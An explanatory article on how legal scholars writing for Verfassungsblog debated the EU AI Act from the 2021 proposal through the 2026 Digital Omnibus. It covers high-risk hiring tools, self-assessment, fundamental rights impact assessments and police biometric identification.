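# Verfassungsblog and the EU AI Act: the debate from proposal to adoption

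## The blog, the law and the posts

Verfassungsblog is a Berlin-based website where legal scholars comment on constitutional law and politics in German and English. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU's institutions adopted it a little over three years later. During those years, the blog's contributors wrote about successive drafts, mostly to object that the drafts protected fundamental rights too weakly.

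### How the blog works

Maximilian Steinbeis, a legal journalist and writer, founded Verfassungsblog in 2009. In his opening post, *Hallo Welt!* (2009), he presented it as the first German-language blog on constitutional law. Verfassungsblog's *Who we are* lists him and Verena Vortisch as the two executive directors and Maxim Bönnemann as chief editor. A non-profit company publishes the blog. According to Verfassungsblog's *What we do*, the site publishes about 800 articles a year, and about 3,500 people have written for it, from students to professors, as well as judges, journalists and politicians.

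Anyone may submit a text. One or more of the eight editors, all lawyers, review it, consult an advisory board when the subject needs a specialist, and take the author through one to three rounds of editing. This process is lighter and much faster than a law journal's peer review. The house style also shapes what authors write. Verfassungsblog's *Submission Guidelines* (2025) ask for a sharp thesis in the first paragraph, which the author then defends against expected objections. This format suits a single clear criticism better than an assessment of strengths and weaknesses.

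Under the policy in Verfassungsblog's *Submit an Article*, the editors do not usually publish people who are involved in a matter as lawyers, representatives or advisers, which keeps lobbyists out. If the editors applied this rule between 2021 and 2024, it will also have kept out many of the people who negotiated the Act and could best have explained its compromises. This may partly explain why so many of the posts are critical.

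The blog mostly publishes single posts, in which one author or a small team reacts to an event. These are free to publish and to read. A debate series, which the blog calls a symposium, begins with a proposal for a common topic, and at least one member of the advisory board reviews the plan. According to Verfassungsblog's *Propose a Symposium or Book*, each article may run to 2,000 words and the series can later become a book. A series usually has 10 to 15 contributions, and the blog charges 200 euros for each, according to Verfassungsblog's *Blog Symposium and Edited Volume* (2025). The organisers of a series can plan to cover a field, while single posts follow the news, so much of the blog's writing on the AI Act dates from December 2023.

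### From proposal to law

The Commission drafts EU laws of this kind. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each adopt a position. Negotiators for all three work out a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council vote on it.

The Commission presented its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament followed on 14 June 2023 (Borges 2023). The negotiators reached a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023. The member states' ambassadors approved the text on 2 February 2024, the Parliament voted for it on 13 March, and the Council adopted it on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. In 2026 lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems through an amendment, the Digital Omnibus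 on AI.

Through all these versions the lawmakers kept the Commission's basic design, the risk-based approach, which sorts uses of AI by the danger that lawmakers presume in them. The criminal-law journal eucrim summarised the four levels in *Commission Proposes Artificial Intelligence Act*:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans these practices. The usual example is social scoring, where an authority rates people by their behaviour and treats those with low scores worse.
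- **High risk.** These systems are legal but carry most of the Act's duties. Software that ranks job applicants is one, and AI safety components in toys or medical devices also belong here.
- **Limited risk.** A customer-service chatbot may operate freely so long as people learn that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** A spam filter has practically no duties under the Act.

There is a good case for this design. A single set of duties for all software would be either too strict for the spam filter or too lenient for the hiring tool, and the Commission also wanted legal certainty for investors and one market instead of 27 national rulebooks. The drawback is that much depends on where lawmakers draw the lines between the levels. The design also fits general-purpose AI models badly, because they have no single use to classify. The final Act has a separate chapter for them.

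Duties depend on a person's role as well as on the level of risk. A provider develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in a professional setting. If a software company sells a program that sorts CVs, the company is the provider, and an employer who uses the program to sort applications is the deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe at home is neither. Providers have heavier duties because they decide how a system works and can correct a fault once for every customer. Deployers have duties too, because they know the people affected and can use the same program carefully or carelessly. The Commission's proposal called the deployer the "user", and posts from the early years do the same.

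### The posts

What a post discusses depends on which draft its author had. Sümeyye Elif Biber's *Machines Learning the Rule of Law* (2021) appeared twelve weeks after the proposal and deals only with the Commission's text. Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Theresa List's *Understanding and Regulating ChatGPT, and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023) criticises the rules on general-purpose AI that the Council had since added and the Commission had not foreseen. Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues' *Europe and the Global Race to Regulate AI* (2023) appeared that November, in the last weeks of the trilogue.

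The blog also collects its posts in monthly volumes, one of which, *Verfassungsblatt Dezember* (2024), has five posts on the Act. Jascha Bareis wrote *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* before the deal, hoping to influence it. Philipp Hacker's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* and Tekla Emborg's *The EU's Pacing Problem* came just after the deal, before the final wording was known. Paul Friedl and Gustavo Gil Gasiola's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) and Federica Paolucci's *Shortcomings of the AI Act*, published the day after the Parliament's vote, assess the agreed law. The only organised series, *The EU AI Act's Impact on Security Law*, began in December 2024 as a joint project with the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law.

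| Author | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Biber | 13 July 2021 | Definition of AI, banned practices, providers' checks on their own high-risk systems |
| Hacker, Engel and List | 20 January 2023 | Rules for large generative models |
| Kretschmer and colleagues | November 2023 | The risk hierarchy, data quality and liability |
| Bareis | December 2023 | Lobbying over foundation models |
| Hacker | December 2023 | Gaps in the deal on general-purpose models |
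| Emborg | December 2023 | How law can keep pace with the technology |
| Friedl and Gil Gasiola | February 2024 | How far the agreed Act protects people from harm |
| Paolucci | 14 March 2024 | Provider and deployer, biometrics, immigration |
| Debate series | From 9 December 2024 | Police, national security and biometric identification |

Verfassungsblog has continued to publish on the Act since then. A September 2026 post on the Digital Omnibus called the changes "more cosmetic than real".

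### Ethics or binding law: an exchange in December 2023

The remaining two posts in the December volume, both in German, disagree about whether talk of ethics helps lawmakers regulate AI or helps companies escape regulation.

Maximilian Wagner opened on 5 December 2023, three days before the deal, with *Daten und Werte* (2023) ("Data and Values"). He starts from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which requires anyone who collects personal data to do so for a definite purpose, keep to what that purpose requires, and inform people again if the purpose changes. Wagner thinks AI developers can barely meet these demands, if at all. He thinks the draft AI Act would make things worse, because it added duties to those in the GDPR and lawmakers had not settled how the two laws fit together. Lawmakers had also let each member state choose its own supervisory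 authority for AI, although the EU's data protection bodies had asked for the data protection authorities to be given that job.

Wagner distrusts that idea, citing two documents. In the Hambach Declaration of 2019, Germany's data protection authorities derived a general right to human intervention from human dignity and a GDPR article, though the article grants such a right only for certain kinds of automated decision. The Italian authority went further in its ten principles for AI in health care. It wanted ethics to guide interpretation so as to exclude choices that are "seemingly lawful" but may discriminate or injure human dignity. Wagner regards this as natural law under another name, an appeal to values that stand beside or above the law a parliament has passed. In his view, authorities with a mandate to enforce particular rules were giving themselves a wider one. He expected them to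 continue whether or not the Act passed, since a failed Act would only leave them more gaps to fill.

Finally, Wagner argues that Google, Microsoft and others could watch all this calmly because principles such as fairness hurt nobody, since they are hard to put into practice and breaches are almost impossible to sanction. In his reading, the industry's warnings of human extinction, calls for a moratorium and forums for responsible AI likewise serve the companies' interests: they make the technology look powerful, help attract public money, slow competitors down and distract from the laws that companies are already breaking. This is known as ethics-washing. His remedy is well-made law and effective enforcement.

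Hannah Ruschemeier, a legal scholar, and Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher, replied on 15 December with *Daten, Werte und der AI Act* (2023). They accept that ethics-washing exists but think it is now the lesser problem. They argue that large companies have learned to ask for regulation and then shape it, partly to keep smaller rivals down, so contrasting soft ethics with "real" law wrongly implies that the law is free of their influence. They also describe a less visible form of influence, which they call epistemic capture, in which companies produce much of the research that lawmakers rely on. According to the Stanford AI Index, which they cite, universities released most of the important machine-learning models until 2014, but only 3 in 2022, compared with 32 from industry.

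Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff therefore reverse Wagner's diagnosis and argue that the draft suffered from too little ethics. It left private standards bodies to decide much of what counts as effective human oversight of a machine and which kinds of discrimination deserve a penalty. They consider these questions ethical and political, and argue that debating them openly would bring more democratic control over the answers. They also think the data protection authorities have expertise in fundamental rights that the new law would badly need. In their view, an authority does not overstep its mandate when it takes discrimination into account, because the ban on discrimination is itself binding law. They warn that rejecting ethics because companies abuse it would benefit those companies.

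On the question of mandate, the reply is convincing about discrimination, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights expressly forbids. But it does not address the Italian principles, and there Wagner's worry seems justified. If an authority can prohibit conduct that looks lawful because it is unethical, a company or hospital cannot find out its duties by reading the law.

The events of that autumn support what both posts say about the role of industry. Bareis describes how Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from the AI companies Aleph Alpha and Mistral, proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for foundation models. Such codes are what Wagner means by ethics-washing, and the companies sought them through the legislative process, as Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff describe. The attempt succeeded only in part, since the final Act contains binding duties for these models.

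Both posts are quick to treat the industry's warnings as publicity. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff regard the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models, as a PR stunt. Emborg, writing within days of them, pointed out that thousands of academics and other experts had signed it too, and urged policymakers to work out how an emergency brake on AI would work in practice. Neither German post really allows for the possibility that a warning is correct even if a company profits from it.

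The lawmakers let the GDPR and the AI Act apply side by side for a respectable reason. The GDPR protects people whose data someone processes, whatever the technology, while the AI Act regulates products, including many that involve no personal data. Any special exemption for AI developers would have taken existing rights away from individuals. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI (2026), confirmed in March 2026 that data protection law applies alongside the Act and that the authorities keep all their powers and gain some new ones. Wagner was therefore right that developers would have to satisfy both laws. They must name a definite purpose for data that train a model with thousands of possible uses, and how they can do so remains a problem for data protection law. Member states also kept their choice of supervisor, except in sensitive areas such as policing and migration,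 where they must appoint the data protection authority or a body of equal independence.

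## High-risk systems: classification, self-assessment and enforcement

A system can become high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) of the AI Act covers AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside check before sale. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III under eight areas, including education, employment, policing and migration. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk because the employment entry names recruitment and selection. The critics on Verfassungsblog accepted that such software needs rules but objected that the Act leaves most of the checking to the companies that sell it.

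### One hiring tool, from design to complaint

Suppose a software company builds a tool that scores job applicants from their CVs and sells it to an employer. As the provider, the company must meet most of its duties before the first sale. It must look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them (Article 9), examine its training data for bias (Article 10) and write technical documentation (Article 11). The tool must keep logs, come with usable instructions, let a person oversee and overrule it (Articles 12 to 14), and be accurate and secure (Article 15).

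The provider next carries out a conformity assessment. For a hiring tool, Article 43(2) prescribes internal control, a procedure described in Annex VI that involves no outsider. The provider checks its own quality management, compares its documentation with the Act's requirements and confirms that it developed the tool as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers itself and the tool in an EU database (Article 49).

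The employer, as deployer, must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it uses the tool (Article 26). A rejected applicant can ask the employer what part the tool played in the decision (Article 86), and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority (Article 85). The authority can demand documents, order corrections and fine the company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Article 99). Friedl and Gil Gasiola welcomed the right to complain but regretted that lawmakers had deleted the authorities' duty to respond, without which an applicant cannot insist on an investigation.

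### What counts as AI

In July 2021 Biber criticised the Commission for trying to define AI at all. The proposal covered software that used listed techniques (machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based methods, statistics) and produced outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". She asked whether this included software whose objective a computer had set. She also argued that the field changes too fast for any definition to win wide acceptance, and that a very detailed one gives providers loopholes. She wanted lawmakers to focus on the uses that endanger rights.

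The lawmakers kept a definition but addressed some of these points. Article 3(1) has no list of techniques, and a system's objectives may be "explicit or implicit", whoever set them. The test is now whether the system infers from its input how to produce its output. This leaves a gap of the kind Biber predicted. Software that applies an employer's formula of two points for a degree and one for each year of experience only carries out rules that people wrote, so recital 12 of the Act excludes it. Yet the formula can disadvantage women who took career breaks, just as a trained model can.

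The Act still needed some limit on its scope, because otherwise it would apply to every spreadsheet in a personnel department. Discrimination law applies to spreadsheet formulas whether or not the Act does. Within that limit, lawmakers largely regulated by use, as Biber wanted, since Annex III is a list of uses.

### Should providers check themselves?

Biber's objection to self-assessment is stronger. The Commission had written that high-risk systems pose "significant risks" to fundamental rights, yet it let providers assess their own systems, a procedure borrowed from product safety law. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had also warned against relying heavily on such checks. Biber wanted external bodies to assess every high-risk system, and wrote that the proposal required this only for biometric identification.

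Friedl and Gil Gasiola likewise described biometrics as the only exception to self-assessment in the agreed text. Both posts overstate the protection. The European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of the provision, lets the provider of a biometric system choose how it is assessed if the provider has applied harmonised standards in full. It can check the system itself, through internal control, or go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body is compulsory if there are no standards or substitute rules from the Commission, or if the provider has applied the standards only in part. The 2021 proposal already contained this choice. Both posts also omit AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which goes through the assessment procedure for the product, often involving a notified body.

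Two weeks after Biber's post appeared, a reader, Nick Reiners, replied in the comments. Biber had counted seven oversight institutions and wondered why the law needed so many. Reiners pointed out that all except the European Artificial Intelligence Board were established parts of EU product law, into which the Act fits AI. He defended self-assessment as a concession to start-ups, which could not easily afford outside checks. He added that the GDPR had strengthened Google and Facebook because only they could afford to comply. In 2023 another reader asked for the research behind that claim and got no answer, but the point about start-ups does not depend on it, because an outside assessment is harder to afford for a company of ten people than for Google.

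The system does come from product law, as Reiners said, but that law suits hiring tools less well than toys. Authorities find dangerous toys partly because children get hurt and parents complain. An applicant whom a hiring tool scores too low sees only a rejection and cannot compare scores with anyone, so a fault can stay hidden for years. Outside bodies might not find it either, since they mainly review the provider's quality management and documents, although they can demand data and further tests. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can later extend outside checks to the other uses in Annex III, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

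### The exemption in Article 6(3)

The Commission's proposal treated every use on the Annex III list as high-risk. Lawmakers later added an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, an online edition of the amended text, a provider can rely on any of four grounds. The system's intended purpose must be:

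- a narrow procedural task, such as turning CVs into a table with uniform columns;
- improving something that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a rejection letter;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by translating CVs before a recruiter reads them.

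Without the exemption, a translation program would have the same duties as a scoring tool merely because a personnel department used it for hiring.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whatever ground for exemption the provider claims. Profiling, in the GDPR's sense, means processing personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. The applicant-ranking tool does this, so its provider cannot use the exemption. Disputes are more likely over simpler tools. The maker of a program that discards every CV without a required certificate could say that it only checks a formal fact and evaluates nobody, even though it still excludes applicants from the job.

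Friedl and Gil Gasiola, who do not mention the profiling rule, called the exemption a considerable improvement on earlier drafts. Those drafts would have let providers exempt themselves without registering, so authorities would hardly ever have found out. Under Articles 6(4) and 49(2), a provider claiming the exemption must document its reasoning before sale, show that documentation to an authority on request, and register the system. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it can impose the full high-risk duties. Providers who misclassify a system to escape the rules face fines.

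The two authors still expected companies to abuse the exemption by stretching phrases such as "preparatory task", and thought authorities might lack the staff to investigate. They also pointed to automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine's suggestion, which can give even a preparatory tool great influence. The wording supports their concern, because each ground for exemption depends on what the provider intends the system to do, however much people rely on it. Their preferred remedy, making providers apply for a waiver, is harder to defend, since authorities too short of staff to investigate doubtful exemptions would also struggle to approve all the harmless ones in advance.

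In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the registration duty for exempted systems. The Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps the duty but shortens the form. The original annex, in Statewatch's *Information to be registered in the EU database of high-risk AI systems*, required providers to list the member states where they offer the system and to summarise why they consider it exempt. Providers no longer have to do either, but they must still name which of the four grounds for exemption they rely on. Journalists and campaigners can therefore see which ground a company chose, but not its argument for choosing it.

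The guidelines on which systems count as high-risk are also late. The Commission was due to publish them, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026, but it had only a draft when the Omnibus appeared in July, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The Commission can also amend the four grounds and, as Emborg had proposed, the list of high-risk uses.

### Leaving the details to standards bodies

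Article 10 requires the provider of the hiring tool to look for bias, but does not specify how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply such details, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Like Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff two months earlier, Friedl and Gil Gasiola objected to leaving value judgements to standards bodies. They added that these are technical organisations with opaque procedures, which industry representatives largely control.

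The EU has made product law this way since the 1980s, and for good reason. Legislators cannot set error rates for every kind of software, and any figure in a statute would soon be out of date. Friedl and Gil Gasiola accept the need for flexibility and mainly want a wider range of people involved in setting standards. The Act goes a little way towards this by requiring the Commission to consult an advisory forum, which includes civil society and academics, before it requests a standard. If the standards bodies do not produce one, the Commission can write common specifications itself. Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a system that meets every requirement but still endangers fundamental rights. But none of these provisions gives job applicants ranked by a hiring tool a vote on what gap is acceptable.

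### When a deployer becomes a provider

In *Shortcomings of the AI Act* (2024), Paolucci thought the Act unclear about which changes to a system count as a "substantial modification", which transfers the provider's duties to the deployer who makes it. Article 3(23) does define the term, as a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An employer's retraining of the ranking tool on its own past hires might or might not qualify, depending on what the provider's documents anticipated.

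The rule is clearer for an employer that asks a general chatbot to rank applicants. The employer gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose and so becomes its provider under Article 25. The European Union spelled out in the Omnibus what help the original provider owes in such cases: technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing, with fines for refusal. A chatbot company can escape this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which leaves the employer with obligations it can hardly fulfil alone.

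Data protection law assigns its own roles, based on control. Paolucci expected the deployer usually to be the "controller", who decides why and how to process personal data, and the provider to be a "processor" acting on the controller's behalf. But a provider with real control over the system could become a controller too. She found no settled answer on how much control that takes, so a rejected applicant may not know which company must answer a request for their data.

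### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Early drafts placed almost no obligations on deployers. Friedl and Gil Gasiola credit the Parliament with remedying this by adding the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). Under the Parliament's version, deployers had to assess a system's foreseeable effects, especially on marginalised and vulnerable groups, and reduce them. They also had to involve representatives of those affected, such as equality bodies and consumer protection agencies.

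The trilogue narrowed this duty. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, it now applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to anyone who uses a high-risk system for credit scoring or for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, whom it may affect, what the specific risks are, how humans will oversee it, and what they will do if the risks materialise. They then send the results to the market surveillance authority.

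A private firm that ranks applicants for its own jobs therefore does not need a FRIA. A city council using the same tool does.

Friedl and Gil Gasiola objected that this lets most private deployers "off the hook", that a duty to plan a response to harm had replaced the duty to prevent it, and that consulting affected groups was no longer required. Recital 96 still suggests such consultation but does not require it. The lawmakers could answer that the provider must reduce risks in every high-risk system before selling it, and that a separate assessment by each small employer would be more likely to add paperwork than protection. They also had reason to put public services first, because people often cannot go elsewhere for them. But that reasoning is weak for hiring, because rejection by a private employer harms an applicant as much as rejection by a council, and private firms employ most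 people.

The GDPR closes much of the gap. The private firm will usually need a data protection impact assessment, which Article 35 requires for systematic and extensive automated evaluations that lead to significant decisions about people. This assessment covers risks to people's rights generally. Article 35 also requires the firm to seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate", which Article 27 of the AI Act does not. But the firm normally keeps the assessment to itself, and consults the data protection authority only if a high risk remains.

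Organisations that must carry out both assessments may struggle to distinguish them. Paolucci predicted that the two would be "mixed up", because the original Article 27(4) said only that the FRIA should complement the data protection assessment. The European Union has since allowed deployers to cross-refer to the data protection assessment or copy the relevant parts, and the AI Office's template must provide for this. The change saves work, but a deployer in a hurry may copy a data protection document without checking whether the tool treats older applicants fairly.

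### Enforcement and the postponement

Enforcement is mainly a national task, and in *The Looming Enforcement Crisis in European Digital Policy*, Demková and De Gregorio (2025) doubted that the authorities would coordinate it well. Each member state may appoint several market surveillance authorities, which must cooperate with the data protection authorities, and the EU's other digital laws have their own supervisors. An applicant who thinks the tool discriminates by age might complain to a market surveillance authority, a data protection authority or an equality body. National regulators also differ in funding and expertise, so a company may face more active enforcement in one country than in another.

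Demková and De Gregorio were also concerned about the independence of market surveillance authorities, which will handle complaints about fundamental rights. These authorities do not yet have to meet the standard of "complete independence" that the EU's Court of Justice requires of data protection authorities. Article 70 requires them to act independently and impartially, which is a weaker guarantee. Demková and De Gregorio offered a research agenda rather than a reform plan, and suggested building on the duty of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties. The Court had relied on that duty in *Meta Platforms* when it allowed competition authorities to consider whether a company complied with the GDPR.

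The Omnibus deals with part of the problem. Market surveillance authorities must now obtain documents for equality bodies and similar institutions without undue delay, and the authorities and these bodies must cooperate. If one company makes both the hiring tool and the general-purpose model it runs on, the AI Office supervises that company, while national authorities still supervise the employer.

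The best-known change delays the duties for high-risk systems. Those for uses on the Annex III list, including hiring, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The European Union said that standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities, so keeping the old dates would have raised costs unnecessarily.

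For some tools the delay could last much longer. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before the starting date unless its design changes significantly, and the provider may keep selling units of the same model. A company that launches its ranking tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could still sell it to private employers years later without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, which limits the loophole, but the rule gives companies a reason to keep their changes small.

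Verfassungsblog's contributors disagree about the direction of these reforms. In January, Bieker and Nolan's *European AI FOMO* (2026) argued that fear of missing out on AI was driving the Commission to deregulate. In September, Vera Lúcia Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) took nearly the opposite view, arguing that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus mostly bought time. She thinks a single standard for fields as different as health care and policing will mean little in some of them. She also notes a shortage of notified bodies qualified under several laws at once, and argues that such complicated rules favour companies with money and lawyers without protecting anyone's rights.

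Raposo's criticism fits medical devices better than hiring tools. Providers of hiring tools assess themselves, so a shortage of notified bodies does not delay them, and the Omnibus offers smaller firms some relief, including simpler technical documentation. It also lets employers, as well as providers, process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. But makers of hiring tools lack a finished standard, and sixteen more months (Raposo counts seventeen) will help only if the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC use them to finish it. The duties begin on 2 December 2027 even if the standards are not ready.

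## Biometric identification by police and at borders

Remote biometric identification identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Police can do this live, as people walk past a camera, or later, from recordings, which the AI Act calls "post" identification. Unlocking a phone with one's face is different, because the phone only checks whether its owner is holding it. While the dispute over hiring tools was mainly about who should check them, lawmakers argued about whether police should use live identification at all. The legal scholar Johanna Hahn wrote in Verfassungsblog's December 2024 series that no other topic in the negotiations had been as heated.

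### How the rule changed

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned police from using live identification in publicly accessible spaces such as streets and stations. Peuker (2023), in *Kompetenzgrenzen der europäischen KI-Regulierung im Bereich der Gefahrenabwehr und Strafverfolgung*, summarises the reasons. Live systems intrude on the privacy of a large part of the population, create a feeling of constant surveillance and may deter people from demonstrating. They also leave little time to correct a wrong match before officers act on it. The proposal allowed three exceptions: finding victims and missing children, averting an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding people suspected of serious crimes.

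In June 2023 the Parliament voted to delete the exceptions and to extend the ban beyond the police to anyone using live identification in public. The December deal returned to the Commission's model, with a shorter list of offences.

| | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Ban for police, with three exceptions | Ban for everyone, without exceptions | Ban for police, with three exceptions |
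| Offences that justify a live search for a suspect | 32 types, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | None | 16 types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
| Identification from recordings | High-risk, no approval required | Ban, unless a judge approves a search over a serious crime | High-risk, approval required for some police searches |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk in policing and migration | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, otherwise high-risk |

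The text drawn up after the deal loosened the rule on police searches of recordings. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal member of the European Parliament, complained that it let police search recordings without court approval, which the negotiators had not agreed to. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an 'attack on civil rights'*, the original agreement had allowed such searches only under certain conditions.

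### One suspect, three searches

Suppose a man robs a jeweller at gunpoint and escapes. The police know his name, have his photograph and want to use the cameras at the main station to identify him in real time.

This search is prohibited unless the country has passed a law allowing it, and even then it is subject to conditions. Armed robbery is one of the 16 offences in Annex II, but it qualifies only if the national maximum sentence is at least four years. Under Article 5, the police must first assess the effects on fundamental rights, register the system and obtain approval from a judge or an independent administrative authority. The approval must limit the search in time, place and target. In an emergency, the police may start at once and request approval within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete everything if approval is refused. They must also report each use to the market surveillance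 and data protection authorities.

The police may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based on a match alone. This rule is necessary even when the system is accurate. If a system searching for a robber at a station wrongly matches one passer-by in 10,000, and 100,000 people pass through that day, it will flag about ten innocent people, and perhaps the robber.

Next, the police compare the man's photograph with last week's station recordings. The Act permits this as a high-risk use, with conditions. Article 26(10) requires approval beforehand or within 48 hours, whether or not the case is urgent. An administrative authority that is not independent can give approval, as long as a court can review the decision. The police need no approval if they do not yet know who the robber is and compare his face with their files to find a first suspect, provided they rely on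 verifiable facts linked to the crime. The 16-offence list does not apply either, so a shoplifting case could qualify. Article 26(10) does forbid untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person.

This rule on recordings is one of the high-risk duties that lawmakers postponed to December 2027. Police systems already on the market by then may have until August 2030. Until the rule applies, national law and EU data protection law for the police govern such searches.

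Finally, an intelligence service suspects the same man of financing terrorists and follows him through the same cameras. If it does so exclusively for national security, Article 2(3) excludes the search from the Act, so neither the ban nor the approval rules apply. Both apply if the service searches for him to help the police solve the robbery.

### Early objections: ethnicity, recordings and judges

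In 2021 Biber thought that the draft ban was open to misuse because it mentioned only identification. A system can sort people by ethnic origin, age or sexual orientation without identifying them. The draft's list of high-risk uses had "categorisation" in a heading, but the entry below it covered only identification. A camera that flagged everyone who appeared to belong to one ethnic group might therefore have fallen outside both the ban and the high-risk rules. The EU's data protection bodies had called for a ban on both identification and categorisation in public spaces.

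The lawmakers addressed much of Biber's objection. Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act classes the use of biometric data to sort people by other sensitive characteristics as high-risk. But the ban names race and not ethnic origin, and its exemption for some categorising of biometric data by law enforcement is hard to interpret. The objection therefore still has some force for police use.

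In March 2024, Paolucci called the distinction between live and later identification futile from the standpoint of fundamental rights, because the same system, built on the same data, can do both, with the same consequences for the people under surveillance. She also wanted member states to let only judges authorise searches, because an administrative authority offers weaker guarantees of independence. In support, she cited *Glukhin v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia for using facial recognition on a peaceful protester.

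The judgment gives Paolucci less support on the first point. The sentence she quotes requires a high level of justification for facial recognition, but it also requires the highest level for live use. The Commission's concern about hasty arrests also supports stricter rules for live searches, since police who work from recordings have time to check a match. Neither argument justifies exempting a first search of recordings from approval. Paolucci asks for more judicial involvement than the EU's Court of Justice usually requires. In its rulings on police access to phone records, the Court accepts prior review by either a court or an independent administrative body.

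Paolucci's third concern was migration. A recital lets police, border and asylum authorities use information systems, without prior approval under the Act, to identify someone who refuses or is unable to prove their identity during a check. She feared that authorities would use this extensively on people who arrive without papers. The recital covers only checks in the person's presence, so it does not permit scanning a crowd. But asylum seekers often have no documents, so they routinely fall under the exemption, unlike most citizens.

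### Does the ban achieve anything?

The December 2024 series had ten contributions. Some covered related subjects, such as evidence from cars and fitness trackers, or banks' software for detecting money laundering. Lena Leffer thought lawmakers should have classified that software as high-risk. Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas concluded in *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (2024) that the exceptions to the ban had turned it into a framework for widespread use of the technology.

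They also argued that the rules would apply unevenly. The offences in Annex II have no common European definition, and some countries do not punish all of them. They wrote that Italy had not put the crimes of the International Criminal Court into its criminal law, so a live search that is legal in Germany could be illegal there. This is true, but the differences follow from leaving criminal law to the member states. The European arrest warrant has worked with a similar list of loosely described offences for two decades.

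Giannini and Tas raise a more serious concern about who can be targeted. Article 5(2) allows live identification only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". Police who fear a bomb attack may not know whom to look for, and a person can be targeted without being a suspect. Giannini and Tas worry that police could put people who are not under formal investigation on a watch list. The authority that approves the search can refuse such names, so protection will depend largely on how closely it examines the list.

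Giannini and Tas also feared that the Act might override national law, because a recital describes Article 5 as a special rule that takes precedence over the directive on police data. Police could then claim a power that their own parliament had never granted. They largely answered this concern themselves by pointing out that Article 5(5) leaves it to each member state to authorise live searches by law, so the ban has no exceptions in a state without such a law.

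Governments have a good case for wanting exceptions. Only live cameras can show police where a kidnapped child is now, since recordings show where she was earlier. The Parliament's version would have barred police from searching for her this way, even with a judge's approval. While lawmakers were considering the proposal, Gikay also argued against a complete ban in *Is it necessary for the EU to prohibit the real-time use*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the three exceptions as narrow. However, the system must scan every passer-by to find one child, and once a city has installed it for that purpose, the police can ask to use it in other cases.

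Johanna Hahn called the rules ["a beginning, no more"], because the Act sets only the outermost limits. Her book, *Automatisierte Gesichtserkennung in der Strafverfolgung*, explains why national law matters here. German police have used facial recognition to identify unknown suspects for about two decades, in her view without any legal basis. She proposes a separate provision in the code of criminal procedure, according to *Johanna Hahn*, Schiemann's (2026) review of the book.

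### The national security exception

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argued in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that Article 2(3) conflicts with the case law of the Court of Justice. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court held that member states are exempt from EU law on national security grounds only when the state acts alone. If a government obliges a phone company to keep data, EU law applies. But the Act exempts national security uses "regardless of the type of entity", so the exemption can also cover a private contractor.

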